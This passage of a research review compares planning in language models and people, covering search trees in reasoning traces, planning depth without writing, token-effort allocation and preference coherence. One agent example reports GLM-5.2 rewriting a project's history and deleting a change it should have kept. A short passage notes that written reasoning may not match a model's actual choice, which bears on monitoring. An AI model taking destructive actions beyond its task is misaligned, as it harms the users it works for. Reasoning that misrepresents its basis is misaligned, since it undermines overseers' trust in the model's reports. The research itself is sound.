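The researchers could also implant false memories by editing a small set of internal states. After one edit, models gave contradictory answers, still identifying Beth as Alice's daughter but naming Daisy as Beth's mother.

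Storing separate links saves work during reading, but the model has to follow them one by one to answer a question. The texts in these experiments contained only two links, so the experiments don't show how many a model can follow.

Newer models can do much better at finding a route when someone else supplies the map. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) reports how often four models planned a successful path through a three-dimensional scene:

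| Model | Images only | Map made by the model | Accurate map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% | 35.5% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.6% | 15.6% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.8% | 18.2% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.5% | 11.0% | 66.2% |

Models succeeded 55 to 70 percentage points more often with an accurate map than with their own maps. Most failures therefore came from misjudging the scene rather than choosing a bad route. When the researchers also marked the target on the accurate map, the remaining failures were mainly collisions.

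### Search trees in four-in-a-row

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, resembles the think-aloud protocols that Newell, Shaw and Simon collected from students. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used these traces to study how models play four-in-a-row, a game in which van Opheusden and colleagues had estimated that people plan about four to six moves ahead. Models have probably seen much less four-in-a-row than chess or Go in training, so they are less likely to be playing from memory.

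Twenty-seven models played one another, with four games per pair and 1,404 in all. Companies release only summaries of the reasoning for 13 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The analysis covered 9,696 reasoning traces from the other 14, such as DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen and Kimi.

GPT-5 converted each trace into a decision tree. The first level contained the model's candidate moves, the second contained the expected replies, and so on. To check the method, a person did the same for 140 traces. GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the person's in 98.6% of cases and were identical in 75.0%. The rest typically differed by a single move.

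The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models, with a mean of 1.78. At a depth of one ply, the trace includes moves the model could make but no replies to them.

This is much shallower than the estimate for people, but the measures differ. Chen and colleagues counted moves written in a trace, while van Opheusden and colleagues inferred people's depth from their choices, using a method that tends to give high estimates. Comparing the traces with people thinking aloud would be fairer and would probably show a smaller gap.

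Models that considered more first moves won more games. After allowing for this, the researchers found no sign that models with deeper trees won more. They also ran GPT-OSS-120B at two levels of reasoning effort, and it wrote larger trees and won more often at the higher level. The network was the same, so the extra reasoning must have helped, but this comparison can't show which part of it did.

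### Do models act on the moves they write about?

A model can write about a reply several moves ahead and still choose its move for some other reason. Chen and colleagues tested whether the deeper parts of the trees affected the choice by comparing four ways of predicting the model's move, all using an evaluation function like van Opheusden's.

- The full-tree model evaluates the positions at the ends of the tree and passes their values back by minimax.
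- The myopic model evaluates only the position immediately after each candidate move.
- The discounted model combines the two.
- The no-tree model ignores the trace and evaluates every legal move.

When the opponent is about to move, the discounted model gives a position the value

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × lowest V among the positions that follow

where h(s) is the evaluation of the position itself. It uses the highest value instead when the language model is about to move. In this formula, γ is the weight on positions deeper in the tree. If γ is 0, the formula gives the myopic model, and if γ is 1, it gives the full-tree model.

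Suppose a trace considers two moves. Move A leads to a position worth 4, but the opponent can reply in a way that lowers this to −5. Move B leads to a position worth 1, and the opponent's best reply lowers this to 0.

| Model | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 4 | 1 | A |
| Discounted, γ = 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | A |
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | B |
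| Full-tree (γ = 1) | −5 | 0 | B |

A language model that writes down the damaging reply and still plays A behaves like the myopic model.

One of the 14 language models produced too few usable trees for this analysis. For each of the other 13, the myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model. When only one of the two was right, it was the myopic model 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every language model. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search improved predictions of people's moves.

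The no-tree model did worse than the myopic one, so knowing which moves a trace had considered helped. It helped most with language models that considered only a few moves, since they had already done most of the selection before comparing those moves.

A player who is myopic in this sense can still respond to threats, as the Intuitive Gamer model of human beginners does. The evaluation function gives a separate weight to the lines of whichever player moves next. After the language model moves, that player is the opponent, so this weight applies to the opponent's threats. Language models that gave these threats more weight tended to win more games.

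The full-tree model might also have predicted moves poorly because its evaluation function scored deeper positions inaccurately, even if the language models were searching well. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a more general set of 15 features. The myopic model still fitted every language model better than the full-tree model did, and the best value of γ was 0 for ten of them. For the other three it was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44, so those models may have given deeper positions some weight.

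### Removing parts of the reasoning

Chen and colleagues also tested directly how the traces affected the models' choices. They removed paragraphs from three models' traces, gave each model its edited trace, and had it choose again without further reasoning.

| Paragraphs removed | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% |
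| The final decision and the longest discussion of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0% and 0.4% |
| As in the second row, but keeping paragraphs that name only the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5% |
| As in the fourth row, but also keeping paragraphs that name only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1% and 2.4% |

The second row shows that what a model writes about a move affects whether it chooses that move. But the paragraphs about the move itself were nearly enough to restore the original choice, and adding the opponent's replies made little difference. The researchers concluded that deeper search has a negligible effect on the decision.

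This test can miss the influence of deeper analysis. A model might work through several replies in its trace and then write, in a new paragraph, that the candidate move is strong. The researchers would have kept that paragraph because it names only the candidate move, even though its verdict might depend on the replies they removed. The test shows that a model seldom needs to reread its deeper analysis when it chooses. The stronger claim, that the analysis never influenced the choice, depends more on how well the myopic model fitted.

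Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons for this short-sightedness. Transformers may be bad at passing values back through a tree when the relevant moves are scattered across a long text. Models may also have learned to look for obvious threats instead of comparing where different lines of play end. Or they may give little weight to their own lookahead because a mistake in predicting one position carries over into every later one. In that case, ignoring the deeper moves could be a sensible shortcut, although not writing them out at all would save time.

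The study covers only one game, four-in-a-row, and none of its models is as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Leaving out the models with hidden traces also removed several of the tournament's leading models. The results are good evidence about how a group of slightly older models played this game, but they can't show that language models in general ignore their own lookahead.

### Planning without writing anything down

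A trace may also leave out some of the reasoning. After the researchers removed everything about the chosen move from the trace, the three models still chose that move 40% to 68% of the time. The models must have relied on the rest of the trace or on calculations they had not written down.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far models can plan without writing. They gave models a list of connections in a random order, with a start and a target, and asked only for the first step of the route. For example:

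4–2, 7–9, 1–4, 9–3, 7–1, 3–8. Start at 7 and reach 2.

The first step could be to 9 or to 1, and the numbers themselves don't show which is right. Working backwards from 2 gives 4, then 1, then 7, so the answer is 1. This problem has three steps and two branches. All the branches in a problem have the same length, so a model can't find the answer by looking only near the start.

The researchers allowed for lucky guesses by scoring each model with

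skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of branches. A model that is right 70% of the time has a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. Xu and colleagues credited a model with a given depth if it did clearly better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained only on this task | 3 |
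| Qwen 2.5-7B | Further training on this task | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Further training on this task | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training on this task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

A model's size affected the depth it could handle much less than the number of branches. GPT-5.4's performance also fell gradually with depth, with an average skill close to 1 at four steps, 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six.

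The models seem to struggle partly with discovering a method. During training, each model saw problems of a single depth and learned only whether its final answer was right, so a model that traced most of the route correctly got no credit. Models trained on six-step problems never did better than guessing, but some models trained on shorter problems could solve problems of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead because their training included easy problems as well as hard ones. The lower limits in the table therefore depend on how the models were trained and are not fixed limits of transformers.

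Writing the steps down removed the difficulty for Qwen models. After about 20 training updates on listing the route backwards from the target, they solved twenty-step problems, the longest tested, almost perfectly. Each step a model writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so a twenty-step problem becomes twenty easy one-step problems. GPT-5.4 was not tested in this experiment, so the seven-step and twenty-step results come from different models. The task also has only one route back from the target, whereas a game position usually offers many moves to compare at every step.

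Xu and colleagues consider their results encouraging for monitoring AI systems by reading their reasoning, because a model that has to write out a long plan can't easily hide it. Chen and colleagues' results suggest caution, because a model's written reasoning can also describe lookahead that has little to do with its final choice.

### Learning to prefer central places

In the experiment by Correa and colleagues, people's choices of subgoals closely followed betweenness centrality, although this measure is hard to calculate. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) tested whether practice alone could produce a preference for central places.

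Small neural networks were trained to find shortest paths in the 30 eight-location networks from Correa's experiment and in 50 larger ones, with a quarter of the trips held back for testing. When a trip had several shortest paths, each was equally likely to appear in training. The neural networks still chose the path through more central locations more often than chance. Central locations appear in the solutions to many trips, and the neural networks seem to have carried a preference for them over to new trips.

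The effect was small, but it appeared in several kinds of neural network and remained when the researchers added short trips to balance how often each location came up. It did not appear in networks trained on random walks or on routes that visit every location once, so the preference seems to come from learning efficient routes rather than from learning the connections alone.

This plausibly explains how people could favour central places without calculating anything about them. They would only need to find good routes and remember what the routes had in common. But the networks trained for tens of thousands of updates, while people in Correa's experiment made 30 longer trips.

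A network can prefer routes through a central place without choosing that place as a subgoal. Li and McClelland studied this using networks that could fill in the locations of a route in any order. If these networks had planned as people say they do, they should have filled in the central locations first. Instead, they tended to start with less central locations and add the central ones partway through.

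### Newer models and longer tasks

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, the questions that people had answered in 258 experiments. Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. The best accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers to text questions and 43% for questions about videos. Two halves of the human data agreed much more closely, at 93% for text and 92% for videos. Most of the experiments concern everyday judgements, such as who is to blame for an accident, so the results provide little evidence about planning. The score also measures resemblance to people, so a model that planned better than they do would score lower.

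In many of the planning tests, a model must give a single answer or move, sometimes without writing anything first. An AI agent working on a long task can keep notes, run programs and check its results before continuing. A model's failure to solve an eight-step problem without writing anything down is therefore poor evidence that an agent would fail at a task with hundreds of steps.

How researchers set up a language model can also affect its performance on psychologists' planning tasks. Liu and colleagues describe a planner that Webb and colleagues built in 2025 from six modules, each run by a language model. The modules split up the task, propose actions, check them for errors, predict their results, evaluate those results and coordinate the work. The design is based on theories of how the front of the human brain supports planning, and it also includes tree search. The whole system did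 well on the Tower of Hanoi, but this doesn't show how well any of the models would plan alone.

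## Do AI systems spend computation where it pays?

When a language model reasons in writing, each token it generates takes time and money. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning typically accounts for about 95% of spending on the tokens a model generates. A resource-rational model would keep reasoning only while the likely improvement in its answer was worth more than the extra time and money.

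### How a model's effort is set

Developers train reasoning models by having them attempt many problems and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. If only correctness counts, extra tokens cost the model nothing. Developers and users can limit its reasoning in several ways:

| Method | How it works | Is it a cost of computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit for one answer | The reasoning has to end when it reaches the limit | Not before the limit |
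| Token limit shared by several problems | Tokens used on one problem are unavailable for the others | Yes, indirectly |
| Effort setting | The user picks a level, such as low or high | Only if training linked the level to a cost |
| Length penalty | Training lowers the reward for long reasoning | Yes, if each extra token lowers the reward |

Similar effort settings can work quite differently across models, as Sun, Kwon and colleagues explain in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026). OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in its instructions, while Qwen3 enforces a limit by interrupting the reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with a numerical effort level and a penalty for each token.

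A penalty per token is closest to the resource-rational idea. The training reward is the score for the answer minus a fixed amount for each token, as Consul and colleagues subtract an amount for each computation when they score a planning strategy. A shared token limit has a similar effect without a fixed penalty per token. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) shows that such a limit penalizes unnecessary reasoning when that reasoning crowds out another answer.

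Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a method that De Sabbata and colleagues based directly on the value of computation. Its reward is

ln P(correct answer with the reasoning) − ln P(correct answer without it) − γ × number of tokens

If the penalty γ is 0.001 per token, raising the probability of a correct answer from 20% to 80% justifies up to about 1,390 tokens of reasoning, while raising it from 90% to 99% justifies only about 95. Models trained this way wrote less on easier problems.

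A simple length penalty can teach a model to give short, wrong answers, so *HMPO* (2026) rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer then gets zero reward whether it took 100 tokens or 10,000, so the model has no incentive to stop early on a problem it can't solve.

### Testing pairs or eliminating them

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, asked whether models could become resource-rational without an explicit penalty for computation in training. They tested two DeepSeek models and two Qwen3 models on 3,000 puzzles with 3 to 16 candidate variables, each equal to 0 or 1. The model saw the results of several trials and one of ten rules, such as "the output is 1 only if both variables are 1", and had to work out which two variables determined the output.

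One way to solve a puzzle is to test one pair of variables at a time against all the trials. Another is to go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs that each trial rules out. The number of pairs grows from 3 with three candidate variables to 120 with sixteen. Hu and colleagues had another language model classify the method used in each answer, and its labels matched human labels on 86 of 100 examples.

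The models mostly tested pairs when there were few candidates and used elimination more often as the number grew. Together, the number of pairs and the number of trials predicted the choice of method with a pseudo R² of 0.16, where zero means no improvement over ignoring both. The number of pairs alone gave 0.147. Pseudo R² is usually lower than ordinary R², but much of the variation was still unexplained.

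The models used elimination less when the output depended on whether the two variables differed. Hu and colleagues argue that these trials rule out pairs too slowly to justify the effort of elimination. A small calculation makes this less clear. Suppose there are 16 candidates and eight of them equal 1 in a given trial:

| Rule | Pairs left if the output is 1 | Pairs left if the output is 0 |
|---|---|---|
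| Both variables must be 1 | 28 | 92 |
| Exactly one variable must be 1 | 64 | 56 |

If all 120 pairs are equally likely at the start, a trial rules out about 43 pairs on average under the first rule and 60 under the second. But under the first rule, an output of 1 eliminates eight variables completely, which leaves a simple list to remember. Whether elimination is worthwhile under the second rule therefore depends on how hard it is to keep track of the remaining pairs. Hu and colleagues did not measure this difficulty.

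Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerged without a reward for saving computation. Their results support only the weaker claim that models change strategy as puzzles get harder. Someone who uses a calculator for any number above 100 also changes strategy, but may never have compared the effort with the benefit. To show that models make this comparison, researchers would need to measure how many tokens each method takes on the same puzzle, calculate when switching is best, and check that models switch at a different point when a method takes more or fewer tokens. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that longer reasoning may reflect limits on what the models can keep track of, rather than a deliberate use of resources.

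### Too much work on simple tasks

Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, give the example of an agent that has to replace one icon on a web page. The change takes two lines, but the agent may spend several minutes rereading the icon library and checking the rest of the site. They measure the waste as

excess effort = (actual cost − lowest sufficient cost) / lowest sufficient cost

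so a value of 4 means the agent spent five times as much as necessary. Their alternative is to start with the smallest plan that might work and read more files only if a check fails. On 121 simulated edits, this always succeeded and cost 85% less than the strongest method that read widely from the start. It cost only 16% less than a method that already adapted how much it read.

Yin and Feng compared fixed policies in a simulator, so these figures don't measure how much effort real agents waste. They also tested a GPT-4o agent on a real software library and found that it read more than it needed to, but by a smaller margin.

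Sun and colleagues ran eight models at different effort levels on four benchmarks. To see what extra effort cost when it wasn't needed, they looked only at tasks that a model solved at every level. On one software benchmark, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost for these tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at its "xhigh" setting. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

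Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 with low reasoning effort. It cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning, because each call had to process the growing record of the model's work.

More effort can also make the result worse. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes thinking can't hurt, apart from the resources it uses, because an agent can ignore the results. But an agent that acts while it thinks may do damage it can't undo. In one of Sun's examples, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort rewrote a project's history and removed a change it was supposed to keep, although it passed the same task at lower effort.

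Models also did not consistently beat random choice when they picked their own effort level from a description of the task. Starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest if an outside check found the answer wrong worked better. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost 17.4% less than always using the highest level. Part of the gain may come from having a second attempt, and many real tasks have no reliable check.

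### Long answers to easy questions and abandoned ideas on hard ones

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same mismatch in single answers. Models tend to write too much on simple problems and reason too little on complex ones, and accuracy often rises with length and then falls. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) tested 14 models and found that reasoning gave negligible benefits on questions that mainly required recalling facts.

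Even a long answer can include too little reasoning about each idea. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between ideas 418% more often. The models seemed to abandon promising ideas too early and keep writing. But harder problems would probably lead to both more switching and more errors, so the figures don't show that switching caused the errors.

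Judging reasoning afterwards can also overstate how much of it was wasted. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the least reasoning the model needs to answer correctly, which separates necessary reasoning from whatever follows. But the model has no access to the correct answer while it is reasoning. If its first answer is right 80% of the time and a check would raise this to 95%, the check is unnecessary in four cases out of five but may still be worthwhile on average.

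Whether more reasoning is worthwhile also depends on how much a correct answer matters. *Exstill* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 solved 31.4% of tasks on a coding benchmark with about 50,000 tokens per task and 34.5% with about 75,000. The first setting used about 160,000 tokens per solved task, but each additional task solved at the second setting took about 800,000. Using that many tokens is wasteful for a minor convenience but could be well worthwhile for an important repair.

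Training can improve how a model allocates computation. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each response by choosing almost no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, it used 76% fewer tokens. Its brief answers were more accurate than its long ones, which suggests that it reserved long reasoning for harder problems.

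### Reasoning length and human response times

People also take longer over harder problems. De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning predicted how long people took on the same problems. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives an average correlation of 0.57 within each of seven tasks and a correlation of 0.97 across the tasks' averages.

Some of this could reflect the length of the questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between question length and people's response times. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning length still correlated with those times after the study controlled for question length.

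Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models on six tasks at three effort levels. The correlations with human times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. Changing the effort level barely affected these correlations or how much the models wrote on arithmetic. Hu and Wang concluded that the effort setting acts as an upper limit, and that training determines how models divide their effort between problems. Sun and colleagues found that the setting acts more like a multiplier, but they studied different models and included long tasks where an agent can keep taking steps.

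These correlations show that many of the same problems are hard for people and models, but not that either spends the right amount of effort. A model that wrote ten times as much on every problem would have the same correlation with human times. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) also cautions that such correlations don't show that people and models reason in the same way.

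### A research agent that divides its budget

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, built a system that allocates a fixed budget of tokens for research. One agent writes and revises plans, and another writes the code, runs the experiments and analyses the results. The system aims to find the best-scoring result before the budget runs out. Both agents draw on the same budget, so tokens used to improve a plan leave fewer for testing it.

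The system keeps competing plans in a tree. It chooses between tested branches with probability proportional to

(average score of the branch)^α, where α = 1 / share of budget left, up to a maximum of 10

If two branches have average scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the system chooses the higher-scoring one 57% of the time at the start, 76% of the time with a quarter of the budget left, and 95% of the time with a tenth left. It explores early, when it still has enough budget to use what it learns, and later concentrates on the branches with the best scores.

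Yu and colleagues compared this system with AutoResearch, which keeps refining a single line of work. Both used GPT-5 and had 1.5 million tokens per task. On twelve AI research tasks, the new system averaged a score of 0.774 with 13.3 attempts, while AutoResearch averaged 0.702 with 27 attempts. One task accounted for much of the difference. Without it, the new system averaged 0.753 and AutoResearch 0.727. These were single runs. Yu and colleagues also tested both systems on six programming tasks, using a smaller model and running three searches per task. The average scores were almost identical, at 0.436, but the new system made about a quarter fewer attempts.

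They also compared a changing α with fixed values on six tasks. The changing α averaged 0.537, and the best fixed value averaged 0.507. This is modest evidence that considering the remaining budget helps. However, the researchers wrote the rule themselves, so the results don't show that the language model would allocate its effort this way. The objective also doesn't reward leaving tokens unused, so it doesn't encourage the system to stop when further research is unlikely to be worth the tokens.

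### Do models think more when more is at stake?

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this question in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*. They gave seven models mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions and one token limit for the whole exam. The models saw how many points each question was worth and could answer in any order. In one version, the points ranged from 1 to 15 and were unrelated to a question's difficulty or position.

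The table shows how strongly three features of a question correlated with the number of tokens a model spent on it.

| Questions in the exam | Later position | Greater difficulty | More points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used more of their budget on the early ones, with little regard for how many points each was worth. This can lose points. If the first question is worth 2 points and uses the whole budget, while two later ones are worth 10 points each and use half the budget each, working in order earns 2 points instead of 20. When told to plan how to divide their budget, the models attempted more questions but did not favour the ones worth more points.

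The exams varied the relative value of questions but not the overall stakes. They tested open-weight models and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, so stronger models may do better.

A full test would vary both the value of a correct answer and the price of tokens. Suppose another 10,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points and cost 10 cents. The extra reasoning is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than $2. Doubling the token price should raise that threshold to $4, and doubling both the price and the value of the answer should leave the model's effort unchanged. A model that writes more whenever a question sounds important would fail the second check. The test should also include questions where more reasoning doesn't help, since people planned more for larger rewards only when planning improved their results.

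Nobody seems to have published a test that combines all these conditions. A model might also fail such a test because the stated points or dollars have never affected its rewards, even if it could learn to respond to them. Training that rewards every correct answer equally doesn't teach a model to think more about answers that are worth more.

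## Should capable AI systems be expected to depart from expected-utility maximization as people do?

People and AI systems both face more possible plans than they can check. One argument concludes from this that capable AI systems will make the same planning errors as people:

1. In a rich environment, no physical planner can do enough computation to maximize expected utility exactly.
2. Every capable planner therefore uses shortcuts.
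3. The best shortcuts depend on the task and on what computation costs the planner.
4. AI systems face many of the same tasks as people.
5. AI systems will therefore depart from expected-utility maximization in the same ways as people.

The complexity results strongly support the first premise, at least for problems with too many states to list, and the second follows from it. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the best shortcuts depend on the resources that computation requires as well as on the task, and the argument doesn't show that these requirements are the same for AI systems as for people.

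In the earlier choice between a sure 6 points and an option worth the sum of two hidden amounts, a planner that lost 0.8 points per computation did best by taking the 6 points without looking, and so missed a better option a quarter of the time. When the deduction was only 0.1 points, the best strategy was to look at the hidden amounts, and the planner never missed the better option. Both planners used the best strategy for the same task given their deductions, so the difference in errors came from the size of the deduction.

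The argument also holds only if people's shortcuts are close to the best ones. If people prune after losses out of habit or reflex, an AI system would have no reason to do the same, even if planning required the same resources.

Without these extra assumptions, the argument supports only the conclusion that every capable AI system will sometimes depart from expected-utility maximization. We can't use it to predict where those departures will occur.

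### How the costs differ

| | People | AI systems | Likely effect on AI planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Consider perhaps tens of positions before a move | Game programs can examine millions of positions a second | Deeper search |
| Memory | Hold about seven items in short-term memory | Can store millions of positions and return to any of them | Best-first search becomes practical |
| Parallel search | Mostly follow one line at a time | Can examine many branches at once | Broader search in the same time |
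| Copying | Cannot attempt a problem again with no memory of it | Many copies can attempt the same problem independently | Fewer random errors |
| Training | Each person has to learn largely from their own experience | One training run can serve every copy | Better quick judgements, so less need for search |
| Reaction to loss | May have inherited a reflex | Have no inherited reflex | No built-in reason to prune after losses |

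Training lets a system do a computation once and use the result many times. Suppose training takes as much computation as a billion decisions. If copies of the trained system then make a trillion decisions, training adds only a thousandth to the computation used per decision.

Copying helps with some errors more than others. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

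error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini answer the same science questions many times and averaged the results. With E attempts, the variance fell to about 1/E of the original, while the bias stayed the same. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.06, averaging ten attempts lowers the total error from 0.10 to 0.046, but further attempts can't bring it below 0.04. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts this way, because it can't undo one before starting the next.

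An AI system could also acquire human habits that don't reflect how much computation its own tasks take, for example by learning from human writing. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task and then do the one they chose. At the same output length, models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Tedious and creative answers of the same length take about the same number of tokens, so token count can't explain the difference. Imitating people might explain it, but this experiment can't show where the preference came from.

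### Which human shortcuts should carry over?

| Human shortcut | Should we expect it in AI systems? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looking a limited number of steps ahead | Yes, but with a different limit | Possible plans multiply too fast for any computer |
| Examining only promising branches | Yes, but not always the same branches | Selection saves an enormous amount of search |
| Taking detours through subgoals | Sometimes, mainly on long tasks | Subgoals save search, but cheap search makes detours less worthwhile |
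| Thinking more when more is at stake | Only if design or training links effort to value | Models in the exam experiment paid little attention to points |
| Pruning after large losses even when it leads to worse plans | Not because of intractability | It is probably a habit or reflex in people |

A subgoal can be a useful shortcut for a person but not for a machine. In the earlier route-planning example, going through a badly placed midpoint made a ten-step route two steps longer but saved the planner from examining 896 sequences. Suppose each extra step deducts 1 point from the planner's score. If examining a sequence deducts 0.01 points for a person, the detour saves almost 9 points and loses 2, so it is worthwhile. If examining a sequence deducts 0.00001 points for a machine, the detour saves less than 0.01 points, so the machine should find the direct route. A thirty-step route would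 have about a billion sequences, and the machine would need subgoals too.

Even a shortcut that carries over may look different, as with the short-sighted move choices that Chen and colleagues found in language models.

### What does more computing buy?

If a planner has b options at each step, multiplying its computing by F lets it search further by

extra steps = ln F / ln b

Chess has about thirty legal moves per turn, so a thousandfold increase in computation adds about two plies of exhaustive search (ln 1,000 / ln 30 ≈ 6.9 / 3.4), or one more move by each player. A millionfold increase adds about four plies.

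Choosing which moves to examine makes much more difference:

| Search method | Effective options per ply | Depth with a million positions | Depth with a billion positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every legal move | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| Alpha-beta pruning with perfect move order | About 5.5 | 8 | 12 |
| The three most promising moves | 3 | 13 | 19 |
| The two most promising moves | 2 | 20 | 30 |

A planner that follows three moves per position searches more than twice as deep as one that follows every move, even if the second planner has a thousand times as much computing power.

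Keeping only three moves at each ply can change which move the search chooses, whereas alpha-beta pruning does not. If the crucial move is among those three 99% of the time, the search will follow a nineteen-ply line to its end 83% of the time. If it is among them only 95% of the time, this falls to 38%.

A better evaluation function can also replace a great deal of search. The earlier limit on losses from shallow lookahead is 2 × γ^k × e, where k is the number of steps searched and e is the largest evaluation error. If γ is 0.9, two extra steps of search reduce this limit by 19%, while halving e reduces it by 50%. Halving the limit through depth alone takes seven extra steps, which at thirty options per step means about 22 billion times as much exhaustive search.

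More computing power therefore won't remove the limit on lookahead. Much of an AI system's planning ability will come from learned judgements about which branches to examine and how good a position is, and the system will make mistakes where those judgements are wrong. It may make them on problems that people find easy, as KataGo did when it misjudged ring-shaped groups.

### Would competition and training remove the errors?

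*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of mathematical problems in AI safety, gives two reasons to expect AI systems to resemble expected-utility maximizers. Competition may favour agents without circular preferences, since circular preferences can lead to trades that lose money. Developers also train AI agents with reinforcement learning, which scores their actions against an explicit objective.

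The mathematical background is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent's preferences between gambles and has four conditions:

- The agent can compare any two gambles.
- Its preferences contain no cycles.
- They don't reverse abruptly after tiny changes in probability.
- Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

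An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Levine adds that a serious drawback of this classical picture is that it assumes unlimited computation.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* makes a more careful claim that allows for limited computation. Strong and general optimization should already have removed any inconsistency in an agent's choices that people can easily find. We therefore couldn't predict any particular inconsistency in advance, even if the agent still had some. Similarly, a chess grandmaster makes mistakes that a beginner can't point out.

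This is plausible for circular preferences, because checking three preferences for a cycle takes almost no computation. It is less convincing for planning errors, because finding a better plan may take more computation than anyone has. Competition can favour a program that makes errors. Suppose an error loses 100 points but comes up by chance once in a million decisions, for an average loss of 0.0001 points per decision. If avoiding it takes computation worth 0.001 points on every decision, the program that makes the error will do better on average. That advantage can disappear if an opponent learns to set up the losing situation, as KataGo's attackers did.

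Several recent experiments tested whether language models have consistent preferences. Wang and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in more capable models, although several models strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports few cycles, with models scoring between 0.957 and 1 for avoiding them. The models did worst on a different consistency test, which checks whether adding another option changes how they choose between the original ones.

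*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a single ranking of outcomes for each model and topic predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used to fit it. But it also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, so a model may answer questions about its preferences consistently without acting on them.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a stricter test. If a model prefers a clean river to a new library, it should also prefer a clean river that is safe for swimming to that library. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison only if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

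| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved consistency at every model size, although the largest model was not the most consistent. Some of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from too little computation, which fits the idea that limited planners make errors. The test is strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. It also measures something different from preference cycles among separate tasks, so these results don't directly contradict those of Wang and colleagues. None of these experiments tested whether a model could find the best plan for a long task.

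### Do errors become random on longer tasks?
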